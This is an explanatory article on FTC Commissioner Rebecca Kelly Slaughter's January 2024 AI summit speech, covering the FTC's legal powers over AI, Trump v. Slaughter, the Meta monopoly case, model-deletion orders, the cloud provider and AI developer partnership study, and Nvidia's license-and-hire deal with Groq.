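# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's remarks at the FTC's January 2024 Tech Summit on AI

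## What was the summit, and what powers did the FTC have over AI?

On January 25, 2024, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave a short speech at the agency's online summit on artificial intelligence (AI). The FTC enforces US consumer protection law and, with the Justice Department, civil antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and anticompetitive mergers. Slaughter argued that the government had mostly chosen not to intervene as social media and online advertising developed, and that this choice had done lasting harm. She said the FTC should apply existing laws to AI before a few large companies controlled the market. Her remarks fill about two of the 53 pages of the official transcript from the FTC (2024).

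### The summit

The FTC's Office of Technology hosted the summit. The commission had set up the office a year earlier to bring technologists into its investigations. The event ran for four and a half hours on a Thursday afternoon, and the public could watch without registering. Its three panels covered chips and cloud computing, data and models, and consumer applications. Slaughter had a ten-minute slot just before the data panel, and she referred back to the previous hour's discussion of how heavily AI startups depend on a few chip and cloud companies.

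The twelve panelists included an economist from the British communications regulator Ofcom, the founder of a chip startup, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow, and the chief scientist for neural networks at the data company Databricks. None of them worked for the large companies at issue, which were Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, though the cloud-billing consultant Corey Quinn disclosed paid relationships with Amazon's cloud business and Google.

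No Republican commissioner spoke because two of the FTC's five seats were vacant. The Republicans Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson had left, and their successors had not yet arrived. The three sitting commissioners, all Democrats, were Slaughter; Alvaro Bedoya, who spoke before the last panel; and the chair, Lina Khan, who opened the summit. Khan announced an inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and she said the FTC would keep ordering companies to delete models as well as unlawfully collected data. Slaughter supported the inquiry and did not mention deletion. Both said, in almost the same words, that the law contains no exception for AI.

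### Slaughter and her Supreme Court case

Slaughter, a lawyer who had long been counsel to Senator Chuck Schumer, joined the commission in May 2018. President Trump nominated her to a Democratic seat because the law allows no party to hold more than three of the five seats. She soon favored tougher enforcement. When the FTC settled a privacy case against Facebook for $5 billion in 2019, she and her fellow Democrat Rohit Chopra dissented, arguing that the settlement would not deter the company from breaking the law again. As acting chair from January to June 2021, she sought Republican votes to challenge the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests, because she expected a unanimous challenge to fare better in court. The Senate confirmed her for a second term in 2024.

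In March 2025 Trump, then in his second term, fired her and Bedoya. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Trump alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Both sued. Bedoya later resigned, and the district court dismissed his claims as moot, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). Slaughter won in the lower courts and briefly returned to her office in September 2025, until the Supreme Court suspended the order in her favor. A year later she joined New York University's law school (Keith, *Former FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter Joins NYU Law*, 2026).

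On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from removal without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, and that people who exercise it on his behalf must answer to him. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, and he classed all of this as executive work. The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld this protection. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the 1935 precedent should have settled the case. She said the Constitution leaves the matter to Congress and the president, who had together built agencies of this kind for well over a century.

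The ruling matters for AI because it gives the president more control over which cases the FTC brings. It did not change what the agency may investigate or prohibit. The FTC administers some 80 statutes and cannot pursue every violation, and in technology cases it often applies terms as broad as "unfair." A president can now fire a commissioner for bringing a case against a favored company, or for declining to bring one against a disfavored company. Roberts thought this control increased accountability, since voters know whom to blame when officials use power badly.

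Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, expects commissioners to interpret open-ended terms with White House priorities in mind. Branch's main evidence is a policy statement that the FTC proposed within days of the ruling, under which federal law would override some state AI laws. The timing complicates this example, because Trump had ordered the statement the previous December, as the FTC (2026) acknowledged in its announcement. By then, though, the Supreme Court had already let him keep Slaughter out of office while her case went on. Attorneys at the law firm Wiley, in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, expect enforcement to follow changes of administration more closely. The FTC's support for Slaughter's approach to AI could then depend on who is president.

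In her keynote of August 3, 2026, *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter*, Slaughter (2026) did not mention AI but discussed what job protection had done in practice. Her best example was Joseph Simons, the Republican chairman in Trump's first term, who reportedly refused the president's calls to use the agency against political speech. She also discussed the FTC's $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon in 2025, which came after her removal and after Amazon had donated to Trump's inauguration. She said she did not know whether politics had shaped the settlement, and she complained that no commissioner from the other party had seen the confidential file and could tell the public. Slaughter lost the case and is hardly a neutral witness, but her point about missing dissents does not depend on whether the settlement was good, and it applies to her own side as well. She recalled that when only Democrats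 sat on the commission, as they did at the time of the summit, she often wondered what Phillips and Wilson would have thought.

At the time of the ruling, the commission had two members, both Republicans. In November 2026, Trump nominated Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection work, to an open seat, and the Senate scheduled his hearing for December 1, according to *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026).

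### The powers behind the speech

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the FTC's authority over AI comes from general laws, most of them decades old. Slaughter relied on those that ban unfair and deceptive conduct, govern mergers, require companies to report large acquisitions, and let the FTC study an industry.

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair methods of competition and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) defines deception as a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. "Material" means important to the consumer's choice. The definition does not require intent. A company that sold résumé-screening software as free of bias, without tests to support the claim, would risk a deception case even if its managers believed what they said.

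A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The company need not have made a false statement. At the summit, Khan gave the example of Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that the FTC had barred from using facial recognition after the chain's reckless use of the technology led to false accusations of shoplifting. A shopper whom a camera misidentifies has little chance of avoiding the harm.

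The FTC explained how it reads this test in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness. A small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. Trivial or speculative harm does not count, and emotional harm usually does not either. The FTC must also weigh the drawbacks of its own remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate. An unfairness case against an AI product therefore needs evidence of a particular injury, not just general unease about the technology.

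The FTC can enforce Section 5 by bringing a complaint before an administrative law judge, whose decision can be appealed to the commissioners and then to a federal court. It can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction. For a first violation of Section 5 alone, the FTC generally obtains an order to stop. Only a court can impose fines, and it can usually do so only if a company breaks such an order or a more specific rule.

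Congress deliberately wrote Section 5 in general terms because it expected any list of unfair practices to go out of date. As a result, the 1914 law can apply to software. But Roberts called the idea of unfair or deceptive practices "startlingly abstract," and Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, urged courts to police broad grants of power to agencies more strictly. If they did, Section 5's breadth would give companies a stronger argument against new uses of it.

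Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that "may substantially lessen competition." The word "may" lets the authorities stop a threat to competition before a monopoly has formed, which lawyers call the incipiency principle. Slaughter invoked it when she said that the FTC had an obligation to prevent monopolies "in their incipiency." The agency had already applied merger law to a company important to AI. In 2021 it filed a complaint against the chipmaker Nvidia's proposed $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia gave up the deal, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Federal Trade Commission*.

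Section 7 covers acquisitions, including purchases of shares, and does not apply to a company that becomes dominant by building a better product. The FTC also has to show that harm to competition is likely, which is difficult in a market as young as AI, where nobody knows who the main competitors will be in five years. To delay a merger during its own proceeding, the FTC normally needs a preliminary injunction from a federal judge.

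The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before certain large acquisitions, then wait a set number of days before completing the deal. Whether the requirement applies depends on the value of the deal and the size of the companies. If a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, agreed to buy a large AI developer outright, both would have to file. Either agency can then extend the wait by issuing a "second request" for documents.

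A merger can violate Section 7 even if the companies properly reported it under the HSR Act or did not have to report it. Slaughter emphasized this because she believed that large technology companies were structuring their investments in AI developers to avoid notification. The FTC can still investigate such investments, but it has to learn of them by other means, and no waiting period stops the companies from closing these deals in the meantime.

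Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the FTC to order companies to answer written questions about their business, conduct and relations with other companies, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The inquiry into AI partnerships that Khan announced at the summit was a 6(b) study. A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel an order. If it ignores one, it can face a penalty for each day of default after a thirty-day grace period. The FTC may publish parts of what it learns, subject to confidentiality rules, but it has to bring a case to make a company change its conduct or pay for past harm. Slaughter called studies a complement to enforcement, not a substitute for it.

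### What the speech left out

Slaughter described harms to markets and consumers: control of chips, computing power and training data by a few companies; exaggerated marketing; loss of privacy; and biased decisions in areas such as credit, housing and employment. She did not discuss the risk that people could lose control of AI systems or that AI could contribute to a catastrophe, although the British government had held an international summit on such risks less than three months earlier. She briefly mentioned the need to "enact guardrails," but she proposed no new statute and named only tools the FTC already had.

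The FTC has since applied the same general laws to questions closer to the control of AI. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, reported that in September 2026 the chairman warned AI companies that people, not the software, would be held responsible for "rogue" AI. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, interprets the FTC's position to be that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their autonomous agents do. On that reading, the FTC could act against a company whose agent injures consumers or is likely to. It still could not license AI models or require developers to get approval before releasing them.

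## Why did Slaughter compare AI with social media, and what did that mean for data?

Slaughter based her argument about AI on a history of the previous digital boom, which she told as a play in three acts. The history covered social media, the advertising technology that pays for it, and commercial surveillance, which is the collection and use of people's data for profit.

In the FTC's transcript, Slaughter describes the first act as the rise of social media amid "nearly boundless optimism" about connecting and doing business over great distances. A few advocates and legislators warned about privacy and market consolidation, but regulators and legislators "policed only the most egregious conduct." In the second act, the 2010s, users, whistleblowers and experts raised alarms about privacy, harm to children, and the largest firms' influence on politics and markets, but regulators were still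 catching up for most of the decade. In the third act, still under way in 2024, a few very large companies controlled advertising and attention, and American journalism and the arts were in crisis. Slaughter also said content on social networks had facilitated a teenage mental health crisis and spread false information that threatened elections.

She concluded that none of this had been inevitable: "Inaction in the face of those developments was a policy choice." She also concluded that delay is risky, because once a problem is entrenched it is "often way too late to correct it." She thought the country still had time to reach a different outcome with AI.

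"Inaction" is a little strong for the FTC's record. The agency put Facebook under a privacy order in 2012, and the $5 billion settlement of 2019 resolved charges that the company had violated it. That looks more like the catching up of her second act. Congress did less. It has never passed a general privacy law for the internet, although a House committee approved one by 53 votes to 2 in 2022. Slaughter called the hands-off approach "government-wide," so she was not blaming her agency alone. But her speech did not try to show that acting would have worked, which is harder than showing that officials could have acted. The FTC's long case against Facebook, now called Meta, offers some evidence on whether it would have.

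### The case against Meta

Slaughter named no company in her history of social media. Khan came closer to doing so in her opening remarks, when she said that a handful of firms had cemented their dominance by acquiring or locking out companies that threatened them. Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, and the FTC allowed both deals. In December 2020 the commission voted 3–2 to sue Facebook, with Slaughter in the majority. It alleged that Facebook had bought the two companies to protect a monopoly, in violation of Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolization.

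The FTC lost its case against Meta after nearly five years. On November 18, 2025, after a trial of more than six weeks, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the agency had not proved that Meta held a monopoly (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025).

Boasberg first considered whether the FTC had to prove a current violation. The agency had sued under a provision that lets it seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. It argued that a past violation should be enough if it was still harming competition. Boasberg answered that this might be a sensible system, but Congress had not enacted it. The FTC therefore had to prove that Meta had monopoly power in 2025, regardless of whether it had such power in 2012.

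Boasberg then had to decide which companies Meta competed with. The FTC proposed a market for "personal social networking," or apps for keeping up with friends, that included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small service called MeWe. Meta argued that the market also included TikTok and YouTube. By 2025, content from friends took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Most of the rest went to short videos from strangers, which algorithms select and which look much the same on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg also considered natural experiments, such as what people did when Meta's apps went down in 2021 and when India banned TikTok. He found that if Meta made its apps worse, for example by showing more ads, enough users would move to TikTok and YouTube to make the change unprofitable.

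Boasberg decided the case on market share. Meta had about 30% of the time people spent on these apps when TikTok and YouTube were included. Without YouTube, the FTC's own expert put the share at 54%, and it was falling. Courts have rarely found monopoly power below about 65%. Since Meta had no monopoly in 2025, Boasberg did not need to decide whether buying Instagram and WhatsApp had harmed competition.

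The timing rule supports Slaughter's case for acting early. A year before, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the same judge had written that Facebook once "so dominated" social networking that a film about it was called *The Social Network*. If the company did have an unlawful monopoly in those years, the FTC sued too late to get an injunction against it. The FTC would also have had less to prove if it had challenged the Instagram deal before it closed. Under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, it would not have had to prove an existing monopoly. *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (Rancour, Schwartz and colleagues, 2025) explains that the government can typically claim a presumption of harm when merging competitors would have a combined share of 30%.

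The FTC might have lost if it had challenged Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012. Instagram was then a two-year-old app with no revenue, and the agency would have had to persuade a judge that the app was likely to become a serious rival. Officials reviewed the deal at the time and chose not to challenge it. An early challenge to an AI investment would face the same difficulty, because the evidence of harm is weakest early on, when a remedy is easiest.

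The ruling is worse for her claim that entrenched problems often can't be corrected. TikTok reached the United States only in 2018, and by early 2025 more than 170 million Americans used it each month. Boasberg's 2021 and 2022 opinions in the same case did not mention it. ITIF's *A Very Heraclitean and Schumpeterian Decision* (2025), from a think tank often skeptical of antitrust action against technology companies, links the decision to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that new products regularly overthrow dominant firms. On that view, competitors corrected the problem after the FTC had failed to do so.

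But TikTok's parent, ByteDance, was already a giant in China, and Meta's other main rival, YouTube, belongs to Google. Slaughter had said that markets consolidated around "a few extraordinarily large companies," and competition among these three fits that description. Unlike Meta, Google lost in court over advertising technology, another part of her history. In April 2025 a federal judge ruled that it had illegally monopolized two markets for the software that websites use to sell advertising space. Competition for users' attention also does not necessarily protect their privacy, since Meta, ByteDance and Google each earn more by learning what keeps people watching. The Meta decision therefore weakens her account of monopoly in one important market, but not her complaint about surveillance.

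The FTC announced on January 20, 2026, that it would appeal. Its competition director, Daniel Guarnera, said Meta had kept its position by buying its most significant competitive threats, according to the FTC. Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) quoted an agency spokesman on the company's "staggering market power" in 2020. That argument helps only if the appeals court rejects or loosens the rule that the monopoly must exist now. The appeal challenges Boasberg's reading of the law and also his factual findings, on which appeals courts usually defer to the trial judge. *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that observers expected a difficult fight.

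Meta answered in August by stressing how little of its users' feeds now comes from friends, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also urged the court to uphold the ruling. The FTC was still pressing for a reversal in early October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). By then Republicans had run the agency for well over a year, so people outside Slaughter's party also believe the government should have stopped these acquisitions.

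### Ferguson's case for restraint

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who joined the commission a few months after the summit and became its chairman in January 2025, accepted part of Slaughter's account of the history but rejected the regulatory lesson his Democratic colleagues drew from it. He set out his position in September 2024, when the FTC published a staff report on nine social media and video companies, based on a 6(b) study begun in December 2020.

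Slaughter could have made much the same criticisms as Ferguson (2024) did in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He voted to publish the report because it shed light on what he called an "online privacy crisis," and he found the amount of private information that the companies collected and kept "alarming." He wrote that many adults could not realistically avoid these services altogether, and that privacy policies were long, vague and "probably intentionally" unhelpful.

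He disagreed with the report about targeted advertising and AI. He argued that targeted advertising pays for free services and lets a new company reach likely customers without an established company's marketing budget. Heavy restrictions could therefore protect the incumbents that worried Slaughter. He thought it arbitrary to treat an upsetting advertisement as a legal injury, and he noted that the law already covers discrimination and invasion of privacy. He wanted policymakers to regulate the collection, sale and retention of data instead, and Congress to give parents more control over their children's accounts.

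On AI, the report criticized companies for using algorithms that favor engagement and called for stronger internal safety departments. Ferguson objected to giving "bureaucrats" binding authority over the engineers and business leaders who create new products. All five commissioners voted to release the report, but both Republicans worried that it placed the FTC on the pro-regulation side of the AI debate, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

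Ferguson's argument about advertising is the more developed of the two, because he could point to a business whose benefits people already knew. Neither side could do that with AI in 2024. Slaughter asked the FTC to act on a forecast of concentration, and Ferguson worried about losing products that did not yet exist. Despite his dissent, they agreed in part, since Ferguson favored limiting data collection in the first place, which would have addressed one of the main mistakes Slaughter identified in the history of social media.

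Some of the harms on Slaughter's list are less certain than her speech implied. She said that content on social networks had facilitated a teenage mental health crisis. The US surgeon general had warned in May 2023 that social media posed a serious risk to young people, but in December of that year a committee of the National Academies of Sciences concluded that research had not shown it to change adolescents' health across the population. Heavy users report more distress in many studies, but researchers disagree about how much of it social media causes, since unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online. Slaughter's case for moving quickly does not depend on every harm being proven, but overstating the damage would make that case look stronger than it is.

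### Training data

Slaughter said large incumbents could control training data, along with chips and computing power. She also said better policy could have prevented "pervasive data collection," among other things. She worried about a few companies holding AI models with access to huge amounts of consumer data. But she did not say when a developer may collect data for training, or whose permission it needs.

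Khan argued the same day that advertising had already given companies a reason to collect data endlessly, and that training models could become another. A company that expects more data to improve its product has an incentive to keep information it would otherwise delete, and to find new uses for information that people gave it for another purpose. Khan said that wanting to refine an algorithm could not excuse violating people's privacy or security.

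She also said that some data was "simply off the table" for training. Her examples were the Rite Aid order on facial recognition and recent cases in which the FTC banned data brokers from using or selling sensitive location data. These orders bind only the companies they name. Other firms can infer what the FTC would probably object to, but an order against a data broker does not settle what a chatbot developer may copy from the web. The agency began work on a general rule about commercial surveillance in August 2022 but had not issued one by the time Khan left in January 2025.

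Khan wanted clear boundaries for scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, partly to protect writers and artists. The novelist Cory Doctorow, who spoke on the panel after Slaughter's speech, doubted that copyright would protect them. He argued that the country relied on copyright by default because it had failed to pass strong privacy and labor laws for the internet. If developers had to license their training material, a few publishers, studios and record labels would collect the money and could still use the resulting models to cut creative workers' pay. Ferguson (2024) objected on different grounds that September, saying that paying the owners of works used in training was generally a matter for intellectual property law, not consumer protection. On his view, the FTC would have little role in overseeing much of the text and art in a training set.

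### Deleting a model

In the remarks that the FTC published, Khan's most concrete threat was model deletion, an order to destroy a model built with unlawfully obtained data. Slaughter had praised the idea in a February 2021 speech as acting chair, a month after the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, which made the photo-storage app Ever.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. For most users the feature was on by default, and until April 2019 they could not turn it off. Everalbum extracted millions of face images from users' photos, combined some of them with public collections, and used the results to develop facial recognition technology that it offered to businesses. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

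The order applied to each stage of this process. Everalbum first had to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It then had to delete the "face embeddings" of every user who had not expressly agreed to their creation. These are strings of numbers that describe a face so that software can compare it with others. Finally, the company had to destroy any model or algorithm developed even partly with biometric information from Ever's users. It had 90 days for the last two steps and had to confirm the deletions under penalty of perjury.

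The final step matters because a trained model no longer needs the photos. If the FTC had required Everalbum to delete only the photos, the company could have kept selling the product that the deception had helped it build. The order also applied to a first violation, for which the FTC usually cannot obtain a fine. Even so, Everalbum had already begun to replace the technology it had to delete. It had closed the Ever app in August 2020, and it said that its newest facial recognition model, released the next month, used no data from the app's users.

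Applying this remedy to a large language model would be much harder. Developers train these models on trillions of words from many sources, and the unlawful portion might be a tiny fraction. Its influence is spread across billions of numerical settings, and engineers have no dependable way to remove it completely. The FTC would have to accept a partial fix or order the destruction of a model that was very expensive to train and that millions of people use. A court might find destruction out of proportion to the violation. Everalbum agreed to its order, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose one on an unwilling company, and a leading AI developer would have far more reason to fight. If the developer had released the model for download, other people would still have their copies after it deleted its own.

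The FTC kept using the remedy against smaller targets. In 2022 it applied it to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, because the company's diet app, Kurbo, had collected children's data without their parents' consent. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, it finalized an order requiring the location-data broker Gravy Analytics to delete its historical location data and the products it had built from it. None of these companies developed large general-purpose models.

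### Quiet changes to terms of service

On February 13, 2024, nineteen days after the summit, the FTC warned in a blog post that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrites its terms of service or privacy policy so that it can train AI on customer data it already holds. Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) describes the conflict behind the warning: developers need data that they have promised to protect, and the easiest way to use it is to change the promise.

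The legal theory was old. If a company collects family photos under a promise to use them only for storage, customers rely on that promise when they upload them, and amending the policy later cannot undo their decision. The FTC cited a 2023 case against a genetic testing company and a 2004 case against the seller of the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program, which had begun renting out customers' information and then revised its policy to allow it. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* concludes that updating a policy without prominent notice or consent is not enough.

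VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* objected that the warning came late, citing a change Google made in July 2023. A blog post also creates no new legal duty, so the FTC would still have to prove deception or unfairness in each case. The larger gap is that the theory protects only people who gave their data to a company under a promise. Someone whose public posts a developer copied from another website may never have dealt with the developer, and so has no promise that the developer could have broken.

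## How did she think a few firms could come to control AI?

Slaughter argued that AI developers need training data, specialized chips and computing power to compete, and that large incumbents can control the supply. Some of those incumbents were also investing in AI developers. She feared the result might be a market with no competitors, or with competitors "hamstrung by their dependence on those same incumbents," according to the FTC's transcript. She said companies had structured some of these deals so they did not have to notify the government under the HSR Act. But an investment that requires no notice can still violate antitrust law, and she was confident that the FTC would investigate where the facts supported it.

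Slaughter hedged most of these steps. She said it was "reasonable to wonder" whether the investments would consolidate the market. She was firmer about companies avoiding notification, but she named no company or deal.

### From chips to chatbots

An hour earlier, Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, had described the layers of the AI industry to the audience. Applications such as ChatGPT are at the top and run on models, which run on cloud computing, which runs on chips. Sitaraman said that concentration increases at each lower layer. Several companies offered models, but three dominated the cloud. One company (Nvidia) led the design of advanced chips, and another (Taiwan's TSMC) led their manufacture. He added that a single company made the photolithography equipment that prints circuits onto chips. This is true of the most advanced machines, which the Dutch firm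 ASML makes, but not of older ones.

A company that controls a lower layer can raise prices for everyone above it or favor its own products. Dave Rauchwerk, who had founded a chip startup, said the big cloud providers also design chips themselves, so a new chip company's most likely customers are also its competitors. He estimated that about 5,000 venture capitalists were investing in AI startups and only 300 in semiconductor startups.

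Jonathan Frankle of Databricks gave a very different account on the panel after Slaughter's speech. "Competition is incredibly intense," he said. He said the major cloud providers and many newer ones were competing for his business, and more chip companies were entering the market. He also said people were using free sources such as Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub to build models that could compete with the industry's best.

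Frankle bought computing power for his job, so his account deserves weight. But Databricks was a large customer, and sellers compete for large customers even in concentrated markets. Small customers had a harder time. FTC staff later found that in 2023 a major cloud provider had written internally that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing on AI chips.

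Frankle also did not think competition alone would produce good outcomes. It had made AI companies secretive about the kind of research they once published and pushed them to release products quickly. Meta had put its Llama 2 model through 14 rounds of testing and human feedback. He estimated that this could take three to six months, and a young company trying to establish itself might not be willing to wait that long.

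### Investments that need no notice

The HSR Act mainly covers purchases of voting shares and assets, so an investor that buys nonvoting shares generally does not have to file, however much it pays. Amazon and Google reportedly hold nonvoting shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This fits Slaughter's description but does not prove her claim about motive, because a developer that wants to stay independent may also prefer investors who cannot vote.

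Her interest in unreported deals was older than the AI boom. In 2021 the FTC published a study of 616 transactions that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had completed without notifying the government. Most were small, but 94 were above the size at which companies normally have to file, and escaped for other reasons, such as exemptions. Slaughter said then that the study helped the commission see "bigger picture patterns" among the largest platforms. (The later court fight over the HSR form concerns what companies must disclose when they file, not which deals they must report.)

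### What the FTC's study found

The 6(b) study that Slaughter supported let the FTC check such suspicions against the companies' own documents. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, asking about three partnerships. The companies supplied information through September. The staff published their findings a year after the summit, in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which gives these publicly reported sums:

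| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Staff used the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud provider invests in a developer that agrees to spend much of the money on the provider's servers. Anthropic reportedly committed to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. The arrangement also lowers the provider's risk. One provider reasoned that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the extra computing capacity or use it for its own work.

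The investors' influence over the developers varied. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one contract gave the cloud provider advance notice of important decisions. Another term effectively stopped a developer from releasing a new model before it was available on its partner's cloud. The developer also could not keep a substantially better version for its own service, which made it harder to win customers away from its investor.

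Changing providers would be difficult even without such contracts. When the staff wrote, developers could use Amazon's and Google's own AI chips only by renting them through those companies' clouds. A developer that had written its software for one of these chips would have to change chips and clouds at the same time. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still going on 17 months later.

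The staff's findings on shared information most closely match Slaughter's fear of dependence, because all three cloud providers also develop models that may compete with their partners' models. At least one provider saw weekly data on its partner's revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. The staff withheld names to protect confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether these examples involve one company or several.

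The developers also benefited from discounted computing, technical help and access to the cloud providers' business customers. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. The FTC staff found that cloud providers were by far the two developers' largest source of money and computing power, which helps explain why the developers accepted the terms.

In the report, staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. An antitrust case would depend on the effects on competition, but staff described analyzing those effects as beyond their scope. That analysis would have required evidence from other companies, including rival developers and cloud providers.

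The FTC announced on January 17, 2025, that the commissioners had voted 5–0 to allow publication. The two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the section on possible consequences, which covered access to inputs, switching costs and sensitive information. Ferguson called it speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism." He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships.

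Ferguson was right that the staff had not shown harm to competition. But a reader who took his advice would miss some of the best evidence, including the cloud provider's admission that it was turning startups away. He also shared more of Slaughter's concern than his dissent might suggest. He wrote that AI could be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and that the FTC had to stop them from weakening that challenge by controlling AI innovators. He was equally worried that heavy regulation would stifle the technology or drive it abroad. Holyoak wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) that the report "leaves no doubt" about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI. She wanted any further work to ask whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech.

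### Nvidia and Groq

Soon after the summit, large companies began to use license-and-hire deals, another alternative to an ordinary acquisition. In these deals, a large firm licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders but does not buy the company. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March 2024, Amazon with Adept in June, and Google with Character.AI in August.

Nvidia followed in December 2025 with a deal with Groq, which designs chips for inference, or running trained models. The deal was worth $17 billion, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia licensed Groq's chip technology and hired several executives, including Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and Sunny Madra. It did not buy Groq, which still operates independently, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing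 Deal With Groq*.

The license is non-exclusive, so Groq can offer the same technology to other companies. Under the HSR Act, an exclusive license can count as the purchase of an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally does not, and a company does not have to notify the government when it hires people. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the license and the hiring each look like normal business on paper. Groq may still be a much weaker rival now that its founder works for Nvidia.

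The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust review. It opened the inquiry shortly after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, Reuters reported, citing a *New York Times* article based on two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia's reason matters because the HSR rules require officials to disregard any device that companies adopt to avoid filing and to look at the substance of the transaction.

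Stanciuc expects this to be difficult to prove, since antitrust law generally requires a change of control and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. That may overstate the difficulty a little, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act also covers buying part of a company's assets, which need not give the buyer control. But the department would still have to persuade a judge that a license and some job offers amounted to such a purchase.

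The department could seek a fine but probably would not try to undo the deal, according to Reuters. Under the HSR Act, the maximum fine is a little over $50,000 a day, so a full year in violation would cost Nvidia up to about $19 million, or roughly a tenth of 1 percent of the price it paid.

Nvidia called the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. The claim about entrepreneurs has some merit, because if Rauchwerk was right that too few investors back chip startups, a $17 billion payment may attract more investors. It may also encourage founders to build companies that Nvidia will want to absorb.

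In 2024, Britain's competition authority reviewed Microsoft's license-and-hire deal with Inflection as a merger and cleared it, after finding no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Closer review might not stop many such deals.

In January 2026 Ferguson said that the FTC was "beginning to examine" whether companies were using such deals to get around merger review, according to Singh, in *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*. He blamed the Biden administration's aggressive antitrust enforcement for making them more common. This is a serious criticism of the approach that Slaughter supported, because a company that expects a long fight over a purchase has a reason to structure the deal differently. But it does not explain the Groq deal well, because Nvidia announced that deal eleven months after Ferguson became chairman.

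### The Microsoft inquiry

The FTC had already sued Amazon, one of the three cloud providers in the study, in 2023, but over its online store, not its cloud business. The agency's investigation of Microsoft, another of the three, covers cloud computing and AI. Khan opened it near the end of the Biden administration, and Ferguson has continued it.

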